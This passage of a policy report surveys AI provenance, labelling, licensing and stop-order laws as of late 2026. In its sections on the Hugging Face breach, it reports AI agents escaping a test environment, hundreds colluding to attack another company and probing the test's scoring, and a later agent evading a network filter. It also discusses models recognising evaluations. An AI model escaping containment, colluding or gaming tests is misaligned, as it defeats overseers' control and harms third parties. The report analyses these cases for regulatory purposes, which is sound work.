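| California SB 942, with AB 853 | Large AI services put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer visible ones, and provide a free detector | 2 August 2026; platforms and sites hosting model weights from January 2027; cameras and recorders from January 2028 |
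| China's labelling measures | AI services add hidden metadata, and visible labels where content could mislead; platforms check uploads and label confirmed or suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) spells out the European duty. Most images, audio and video need both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because the drafters judged no single technique good enough. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Providers must offer a free detector, but they may limit access to the text detector to experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers while it remains less reliable. Anthropic currently limits access in this way.

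About 190 organisations have signed the code, which is voluntary. Article 50 is binding, however, and Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes that companies using methods other than the code's must show that those methods comply with the article. The EU's duty to disclose deepfakes exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, who post much of what appears on social media. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms are expected to reduce serious risks, and labels are one optional way to do so.

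Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the Californian law covers services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. State authorities can seek penalties, but private citizens can't sue. California's rules also address open weights more directly than most labelling laws do. From January 2027, a site that offers model weights for download may not knowingly offer a system that lacks the required disclosures (Mayer Brown, 2025). Federal bills could still override some of these state rules if passed.

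These duties are fairly enforceable against a large AI company. An official can generate a picture, run the detector and see whether the mark is there. They are much harder to enforce against someone who runs a downloaded model, posts the result anonymously and adds no label. The official may be unable to show who made the picture, or even that an AI system did.

### What a developer trained on

The EU also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Using a template from July 2025, developers list the main public datasets and the top 10% of websites by volume of content collected, and state whether they licensed any data or trained on data from other AI models. New models have had to comply since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027.

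California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a similar high-level description, covering the sources of their datasets and whether these include copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. The law sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the lawsuit.

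The trade-secret objection has some merit, since a competitor could learn a lot from a detailed list. But a summary vague enough to protect the secret is too vague to show an author whether a developer copied a particular book. Both laws also rely on the developer's own description. The proof-of-training methods that Ansari reviewed could let an inspector confirm that declared data produced a declared model, but they need the developer's cooperation and are not ready.

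Without that cooperation, a researcher can test whether a model predicts a particular document suspiciously well, a method called membership inference. A model may predict a document well because it trained on it or because the text is formulaic or widely quoted. Duan and colleagues found in 2024 that such tests barely beat random guessing for most of the language models and types of text they tried.

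Watermarks offer a stronger test. If a developer trains a new model on text that an AI system watermarked, the new model may pick up a faint preference for the marked words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* shows that researchers with access to the new model's weights could detect this preference when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked, with less than a one-in-100,000 chance of a false alarm. *A Statistical Hypothesis Testing Framework for Data Misappropriation Detection* (2025) works out how best to run such tests when the new model inherits the preference fully or only in part.

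The method can't detect training on unmarked books or photographs, and it can't show how marked text reached the developer. The web now contains a lot of AI-generated text, so a model could carry traces of Claude's watermark even if its developer never had an Anthropic account.

### Whether one model derives from another

A lineage test similarly checks whether one model was derived from another. It is easiest when one model is a modified copy of the other and an investigator has both sets of weights. Training starts from random numbers, so two separately trained models have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy's weights usually stay close to the original's.

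If the suspect model's weights are secret, the investigator can compare its answers with those of its alleged parent instead. Nikolić and colleagues (2025) gave models the same prompts and tested whether a suspect produced the same next word as its alleged parent more often than unrelated models did. On benchmarks of more than 600 models, 5–10% of the matches the method reported were wrong (90–95% precision), and it missed 10–20% of the real descendants (80–90% recall).

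That is good enough to decide whom to investigate, but not to decide a lawsuit. The models had at most four billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. Precision also depends on how many descendants are in the group. Suppose a test flags 85% of descendants and 2% of unrelated models. In a group of 1,000 with 200 descendants, it would flag 170 models correctly and 16 wrongly. With only 10 descendants, it would flag eight or nine correctly and about 20 wrongly.

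Distillation is harder to trace because a student model trained on a rival's answers need not share any of the rival's weights and may have a different design. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek the same month. Anthropic said it had identified the companies mainly through internet addresses, request data and other account records, so its case relied much less on any test of the finished models.

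Account records can be persuasive, but they belong to the accuser, which in this case competes with the accused. They also show only that somebody collected the answers. To find that the answers went into a particular model, a court would need the developer's training data or a trace in the model, such as an inherited watermark. Claude had no text watermark in February 2026 but has one now, so a similar dispute next year might produce better evidence.

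### Better fakes and signed originals

Many people doubt that any provenance checks will keep working, because AI-generated content keeps getting more realistic. Some detectors are AI models trained to spot differences between synthetic and human work, and they will stop working if those differences disappear.

The argument has a mathematical form. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) considered a detector that sees one AI-generated text and one human text and has to say which is which. They proved that its chance of being right is at most

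½ + d − d²/2

where d measures how much the two kinds of text differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At d = 0.5 the best possible detector is right 87.5% of the time. At d = 0.1 the limit is 59.5%, not much better than a coin toss.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year that an investigator often has more than one sample. A small difference becomes detectable across enough posts from the same source, unless it vanishes completely. This helps against an account that publishes thousands of fakes but not against a single video released just before an election.

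Recent practice supports the pessimists on that kind of detection. The European code makes it optional because its drafters thought the technology too immature. Rijsbosch and colleagues used annotators with substantial experience of synthetic media, who saw no clear signs of AI generation in five posts that the platforms had labelled as AI.

But the argument doesn't rule out watermarks, because a watermark deliberately adds a difference that can be detected only with the key. To everyone else, the text can be indistinguishable from human writing. A watermark does need the cooperation of whoever runs the model, and people who don't want to cooperate have good alternatives, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Better generation therefore makes watermarks less effective mainly by making unmarked tools more useful.

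Signing authentic material avoids the need to detect fakes. *Dream machine* (2026) recounts that Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, has argued for fingerprinting real media instead of chasing fakes. A newspaper could sign its photographs when its cameras take them. Readers could then check the signatures, and better video generation would not help a forger guess the newspaper's signing key.

This reply is right about the mathematics, but practical problems remain. The Nikon case shows that a camera can sign something it should not have, and even a perfectly secure camera could sign a photograph of a screen. Signing helps only people who have the equipment and whose files keep their signatures when shared. If viewers learned to distrust everything unsigned, they would also dismiss genuine footage from a witness with an old phone. Signing seems most useful for organisations that publish regularly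 and can protect their keys, such as news agencies, courts and election offices.

### Origin and acceptability

If all these faults disappeared, and every file, dataset and model carried a complete and unforgeable record of where it came from, some disputes would end. A politician could no longer dismiss a genuine recording as fake, and no one could present an old video of a flood as today's.

But a record of origin would not show whether the content is true. Genuine camera footage can show a staged event, and AI-generated images can accurately illustrate real events. Labels can even mislead. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which an AI label made people doubt true claims, and others in which people put more trust in misleading AI content that had no label.

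A provenance record would not show whether a dataset or model is safe or fair. A developer could license every paper in a collection on dangerous viruses and still train a model that helps people make weapons. A company could document every job application in a dataset and still train a system that repeats the prejudices of past recruiters. Someone would first have to decide that there was a problem, and the record might then help an investigator find its cause.

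Whether a use is rightful sometimes depends on origin. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US judge held that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. The origin of the books mattered only because the judge had decided which sources were acceptable. Another country could decide differently, and a provenance check would work equally well under either rule.

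### Publishing a synthetic video or training on a rival's outputs

In the fourth test decision, someone publishes a synthetic video of an event that never took place. European law requires the AI company to mark the video and a professional publisher to disclose its origin, but it generally doesn't forbid publishing a labelled fake. An anonymous user whose model doesn't mark its output may escape both duties, and then viewers depend on the platform or a fact-checker. If the video defames or defrauds someone, older laws apply, and a court has to decide what the video meant and what harm it did.

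The labelling laws don't apply to training on a rival's outputs. The EU summary should disclose that the developer used another company's model, but this disclosure rule doesn't make the use illegal. Leading American providers forbid customers to use their outputs to build competing models, so the dispute is usually about a contract. DeepSeek allows developers to distil its R1 model. The same technical evidence of distillation could therefore show a breach in one case and a permitted use in the other.

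## Licences, audits and orders to stop

A provenance record supplies evidence, but somebody still has to decide how to act on it. Under a licensing system, an official makes that decision before the activity begins. In May 2023 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale and could revoke those licences. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, gave the idea its fullest early treatment. They proposed safety standards for frontier models, registration and reporting to show officials what developers were doing, and a way to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest option on their list. They thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023 but could be justified for later models that seriously threatened public safety. Several of them worked for companies that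 might need a licence, and they also worried that a regulator might end up serving the companies it licensed.

At the end of November 2026, a developer needed no federal licence to train or release a frontier model. The main bills in Congress would instead license the people who check developers, or let officials stop a developer that has already started.

### Four kinds of licence

| What needs the licence | Everyday parallel | AI example |
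|---|---|---|
| A training run | Building permit | MIRI's draft treaty, for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations |
| A developer | Bank charter | Altman's 2023 proposal |
| A release | Drug approval | China's assessment of public chatbots |
| An auditor | Accountant's licence | The FRONTIER Act's assessors |

A licence for a training run lets an official intervene earliest, but the official has to judge a model that does not exist yet. A licence for release lets the official test the finished model, but it doesn't cover use inside the company, and a thief can steal the weights before anyone applies for it. A licence for a developer depends on the organisation's staff, security and past conduct, so it can cover internal use and many small experiments at once. A licence for an auditor restricts only who may carry out audits.

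China comes closest to licensing releases. Since 2023, companies have generally had to put a chatbot through a security assessment and register it with the internet regulator before offering it to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content, so approval is much weaker evidence about other risks, such as whether the model could escape from a test.

Licensing lets an official judge each case, which a fixed compute threshold does not. Suppose two companies each plan a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, and one of them recently lost control of a model. A compute threshold would impose the same duties on both. An official could approve one run and refuse the other, or approve both on condition that the test machines have no internet connection.

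Someone still has to decide who must apply for a licence, usually by setting a numerical threshold such as an amount of compute. A developer who gets the same capability with a tenth of the compute may fall below the threshold and never have to apply. Relying on an official's discretion also makes decisions slower and less predictable than a fixed limit does.

Licensing also changes what happens when the evidence about a run's safety is inconclusive, and this accounts for much of the practical difference between a licence and an order to stop. An applicant who has to show that the run is safe won't get a licence, but a government that has to show that the run is dangerous won't be able to stop it.

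### Licensing the assessors

The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill on frontier models, would put developers that pass its compute threshold into three tiers according to their size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Model reports, incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
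| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing review by a licensed assessor |

An earlier draft used a single test for large developers, annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, defends the new tiers in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), saying they cover a handful of companies and spare startups. They do, but a company has to meet both tests to move up, so one that spent $20 billion on AI and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used a very capable model internally.

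To get a licence, an assessor would have to show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed assessor and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The assessor would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the assessor would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether those fixes are enough.

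The assessor mainly judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is much more open-ended than counting operations, and two honest assessors could easily disagree. A critical report wouldn't stop the developer by itself. The bill doesn't generally require developers to follow the assessor's recommendations, though Commerce could require corrective action in its regulations. If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce.

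An assessor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored its warning about them. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems. But the bill also protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the licence is the main penalty they face. If only two or three assessors existed, Commerce might hesitate to revoke a licence, because developers would have trouble finding a replacement. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number and independence of assessors.

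If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, Commerce would have until the end of June to write the regulations. Developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an assessor, so the duty might not bind anyone until mid-2028.

In 2025, California legislators proposed two bills on outside review of AI. SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits, giving them a reason to apply. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules on independence, much as accountants do. Neither bill would have required developers to get the state's permission to train a model.

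Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in spring 2026. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as a law to increase transparency and accountability for the largest models. According to Representative Lori Trahan's office, cited in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the federal FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-wrote, would replace the frontier safety laws of Illinois, California and New York.

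That replacement has been the bill's most contested part. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought overriding state laws made it harmful on balance. Broadband Breakfast reports that the sponsors' planned rewrite, which Trahan summarised on 19 November, would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The change would remove much of Bullock's objection, but companies would still face some of the variation between states that they wanted a federal law to end.

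### Ordering a developer to stop

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to frontier developers of every size. The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
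2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most.
3. While it is still in force, the Secretary may replace it with a final order, supported by written findings. This lasts 90 days.
4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, but needs a new finding based on the facts at that point.

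The government could make a developer stop for up to 135 days before having to justify the order again. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would also cover modified copies of the model and, by default, new models trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer couldn't escape it by distilling the suspended model into a smaller one.

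The legal test is less strict than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". On a literal reading, the risk has to be present, but the harm could be years away. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

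The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. The department could act only after an incident had occurred, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow an order before any harm. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, and defying it could cost a company $20 million a day.

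The Kill Switch bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices. That would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26. If the price of computing halved, the threshold would rise to twice as many operations, and the bill could stop covering some existing systems. Falling prices would not weaken a limit stated in operations, but better methods would weaken both kinds of limit.

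The bill's revenue test could also delay coverage of new models. The company must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means a particular model, one released in January 2027 wouldn't be covered until 2028, by which time the company might have replaced it. Homeland Security could fix both problems when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that.

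Senate negotiators have discussed letting the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says that companies could challenge a decision in federal court and that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. The senators had published no text by mid-September. Senator Josh Hawley's older bill would require federal testing of the most powerful models, with fines of at least $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

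Some Democrats want to go further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and that Representative Ro Khanna plans criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the White House remains Republican, so these bills may still fail.

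The federal government has already stopped a release without any of these laws. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the department had learned that Amazon researchers could get around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the controls restricted only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had to suspend access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls later that month. The episode shows that an order can be effective against a company with customers, but also crude when officials adapt a law written for something else. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for the government to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

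The European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model with the help of outside experts, and fine a company that refuses access. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The law doesn't require approval before training.

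### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents in the test broke out of their environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The agents ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models and on another it had not released, according to Roll Call. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack.

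Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says it also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. No regulator ordered the pause or approved the restart.

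The table compares what each law or bill could have done, assuming that the bills had already been in force:

| Instrument | Status, end of November 2026 | The breach | The pause | The restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Probably no report due | The company's choice | The company's choice, under its own safety framework |
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement since August | Possibly a report | Commission could require safeguards | No express power to approve it |
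| FRONTIER Act | House bill | Probably a report within 72 hours | Commerce could order one if the risk met the test | Free unless an order was in force |
| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | Doubtful | Doubtful | No stated test for lifting an order |
| Senate draft | No published text | Outside a power over releases | Outside | Outside |

California's law defines loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was physically hurt. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also be reportable, but not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 315 and the two Californian audit bills might have produced more information about OpenAI's safety practices, but they are not designed to decide when training restarts.

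The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay by a self-described non-lawyer, concludes that any model which breaks out of its test environment would count as a loss of control. That seems the natural reading, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The 72-hour deadline would have started running once OpenAI had good reason to believe that its agents were involved. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July and told the public the next day, so the deadline would not have produced an earlier warning.

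An order to stop would have been harder to justify. The bill lists cyberattacks without human oversight as one kind of relevant conduct, but the Secretary would also have needed a material risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI traced it to its agents. The Secretary could have argued that agents capable of such an attack might do something much worse in the next run, and OpenAI could have answered that it had contained them.

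The Kill Switch bill might not have covered the breach. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, while this breach began in a test that used an unreleased model. A government lawyer could reply that the agents also used a GPT model, which may have met the revenue test if OpenAI was already selling it. The lawyer could also argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents were attacking another company, because the bill defines red-teaming, its main example of structured testing, as testing in a controlled environment. Neither argument is certain to succeed. The bill's text is date-stamped 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, which may explain why it fits the incident so badly.

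These gaps are fairly easy to fix, and at least one legislator wants to. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the bill, is seeking new wording on containment in response to the incident. The July text requires large developers to protect their model weights from theft, but has no specific rule on keeping models off the internet during testing.

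### What a licensor can learn from tests

Closing these gaps would give officials more power to intervene, but they would still need to know when to intervene. Most of their evidence would come from evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves.

Evaluations can run out of hard tasks. METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. It warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If two models solve nearly everything in a test, a licensor can't tell how much more dangerous one is than the other. Harder tasks take longer to write and check, and developers may release another model in the meantime.

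Models can also recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) asked models to tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it, but its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. METR concluded that the agents at Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked.

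Rare failures are difficult to detect even if the model behaves no differently when tested. If a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a dangerous failure, a licensor can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 0.3% of the time. A company that ran a million similar tasks a day could still have up to about 3,000 failures a day. To establish a rate below one in a million with the same confidence, the licensor would need about three million clean runs, and the tests would have to resemble real use.

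A failed test is much more informative than a passed one, because a single escape shows that a model can escape. Licensors can therefore refuse dangerous models more confidently than they can approve safe ones. If they refused every model not proven safe, they would approve nothing, so in practice they have to accept some risk.

Regulators also need people who can design the tests and understand the results, and AI companies pay these people very well. A regulator that is short of experts tends to rely on the staff of the companies it regulates. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the safety certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Licensed assessors would add expertise, but developers would choose and hire them. The main dispute in the Senate talks is over who would run the safety tests.

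Licensing officials can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet, whether staff reviewed the logs and whether the company followed its own plan, all without understanding how the model works. A licence based on these precautions is easier to administer than one based on a prediction of what the model will do, and would probably have been more useful before the Hugging Face breach.

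### Using AI to inspect AI

Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that capable AI might also make inspection cheaper. AI systems could draft safety reports, watch logs for unusual activity and check whether a company's practices match its promises. If these tasks become cheaper as AI improves, rules that are too expensive today may be affordable by the time regulators need them. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest laws under which some duties would begin only once automation had brought the cost of complying below a set level.

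The saving would matter most to smaller developers. A company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a team of auditors. But if dangerous capabilities become possible with much less compute, governments may need to license hundreds of smaller developers, and automating compliance could keep its cost from driving them out of business. Automation could also help officials read the extra reports.

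An AI system can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but somebody still has to decide whether those tests were good enough. The inspecting system may also share the weaknesses of the one it inspects, especially if the same company trained both. A regulator would be unwise to assume that one AI system will always report another, given that 700 agents joined an unauthorised attack. Delaying a duty until automation makes compliance cheap is also risky, because the danger could arrive first.

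### Limits in the US Constitution

In the United States, a licensing scheme also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which makes it difficult for the government to require permission before speech (a "prior restraint"). In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing scheme for lacking safeguards, and held that the censor must prove a film is unprotected and a court must rule promptly.

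Whether this applies to AI depends partly on what the licence covers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld a ban on posting a DVD-decryption program because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Model weights seem closer to the DVD program, since people run them and can hardly read them. A licence for a training run is probably easier to defend than a ban on publishing weights, because training is less like communication.

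The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could face constitutional challenges. Courts could not review one until a final order replaced it, except on a claim that the Act itself violates the Constitution. If a judge treated the release of a model as speech, up to 45 days without ordinary court review would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman*. The developer could also argue that a long stop without a prompt and independent hearing violates due process, although courts give the government more leeway in emergencies.

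Inspections raise a separate problem under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that police could not demand a hotel's guest records unless the owner first had a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. It exempted a few closely regulated industries, but AI may not be one of them. An AI regulator could meet this requirement with a warrant or a subpoena, though this would cause some delay.

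Companies may also resist handing over technical information. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) cites the FBI's 2016 attempt to make Apple help it open a terrorism suspect's iPhone. The FBI got in by other means before a court could decide whether Apple had to help. The paper recommends that inspectors collect as little as possible, for example whether a run passed a compute threshold, and not examine the training data. Trade secrets are also property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals them. The FRONTIER Act reduces that risk by letting companies redact public reports and exempting the assessors' reports from freedom-of-information requests.

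None of these doctrines rules out AI licensing, but they favour a narrow law with clear criteria and quick appeals. Such a law would give officials less of the discretion that makes a licence useful.

### Resuming training after a serious incident

The fifth test decision is whether a developer should resume training after a serious incident. OpenAI made that decision itself in August 2026 and resumed training. About three weeks later, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and then announced a broader pause. This is a good reason to want a second opinion on restarts from someone who doesn't lose money during a pause. It doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, since the later failure may have had a different cause.

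A training licence would let the regulator stop training directly. The regulator would suspend the licence after the incident, and the developer would have to show that it had fixed the fault before resuming. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also stop training immediately, but the government would have to keep justifying the order, and training could resume if the government failed to do so in time.

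Without an order, the FRONTIER Act would affect the restart only through procedural requirements. The Commerce Department could require a very large developer to get a new assessment after an incident. The assessor could examine the logs, interview the engineers and repeat the attack in the repaired environment. The developer could keep training in the meantime.

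## Whether research direction can be regulated

Research direction is the choice of which questions and methods AI researchers pursue. It comes before the training runs, models and outputs that other controls act on. An order to stop training, for example, doesn't determine what engineers research during the pause. They may work on making models safer or on training the next one with less compute.

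A government that wanted to influence this choice could forbid a line of research, such as work on more efficient training. It could slow that work by limiting its inputs, mainly chips. Or it could try to get researchers to pursue a better line, such as safety research, which looks for ways to keep AI systems from causing harm. The four conditions of enforceability hold to different degrees for each:

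| Aim | Observe a breach | Attribute it | Prove it | Punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid a line of research | Hard if the team is small | Easy inside a known company, hard for a secret project | Takes expert judgement of what the work would achieve | Possible, but the idea may already have spread |
| Limit the inputs | Easy for large clusters, hard below about 100 chips | Usually possible through chip sales and cloud accounts | Fairly easy with the owner's logs | Disconnect the chips |
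| Get a better line pursued | Spending is visible, real effort is not | Easy for whoever took the money | Possible for the spending only | Withdraw the money |

Steering research toward safety is the hardest aim to enforce, because a regulator can't show that a company has breached a duty to have good ideas. A law could require a company to use a fifth of its compute for safety research, and an auditor could check the figure. But the company might still relabel existing work as safety research, or do the research badly.

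### How much compute a new idea needs

Limiting inputs looks the most practical, since chips are the part of AI development that governments can best control. But it slows research only if researchers need a lot of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, checked how many chips earlier research had used.

He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or their predecessors. For each one, he found the paper that introduced it, added up the operations used to train every model in that paper, and noted the speed of the hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, including the experiments that tested the design's parts separately. A single H100 running at 40% of its rated speed could do the same work in 28 hours.

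By Barnett's count, about half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap of roughly 10^21 operations, the compute used to train OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2. A cap of eight H100s, one standard server, would also have allowed about half.

Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations. These include faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers can check without training a whole model. Some of the nine still needed many chips for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

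Both caps are lower than the levels at which MIRI's treaty would start monitoring, so at least half of these innovations would have stayed under either of its limits. MIRI's limits on operations also apply to each run separately, while Barnett added up all the runs in a paper. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He also concludes that American export controls probably won't slow it much in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for this kind of work.

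This may be changing. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, and caps at those levels might slow research.

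That projection estimates how much compute researchers would use, which may be much more than they need. A laboratory with 1,000 spare chips has little reason to design an experiment that runs on eight. Under a cap, researchers would probably run smaller experiments, abandon failures sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test.

Other limits of the study make research appear to need less compute than it does. Barnett counted only published successes, not failed experiments, and he missed most of the later work that tested ideas at larger scale. Model developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. The study also leaves out post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google. It is good evidence that small teams can invent useful methods, but much weaker evidence that they could find out which ones work in frontier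 models.

### MIRI's restrictions on research

MIRI's treaty would also restrict research itself, since caps would leave so much of it possible. Scher and colleagues call this "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a halt would fail without it. They worry about sudden progress, which might come without warning, as well as the steady fall in compute needs. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach to AI other than deep learning might need so little compute that the treaty's limits would be useless.

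The draft in Scher and colleagues restricts four kinds of work:

- training methods that would significantly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI towards superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal. A new international office would divide restricted research into controlled work, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited work. Countries could not fund, publish, teach or host prohibited research. This wording is meant to cover projects split between countries, such as one where a company in one country hires somebody in a second to operate chips in a third.

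An earlier draft, *Article VIII* on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, was much broader, restricting any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier models and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer text leaves more harmless work unrestricted, but words like "significantly" and "dramatically" make it a standard rather than a rule. A researcher would have to predict how well a method works before testing it, though researchers usually run experiments to find that out.

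For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the treaty avoids this problem with a list of approved methods. An inspector only has to check whether a method is on the list. But the list applies to runs that inspectors already see, so it doesn't help them find research that two people do at a whiteboard.

### Looking for forbidden research

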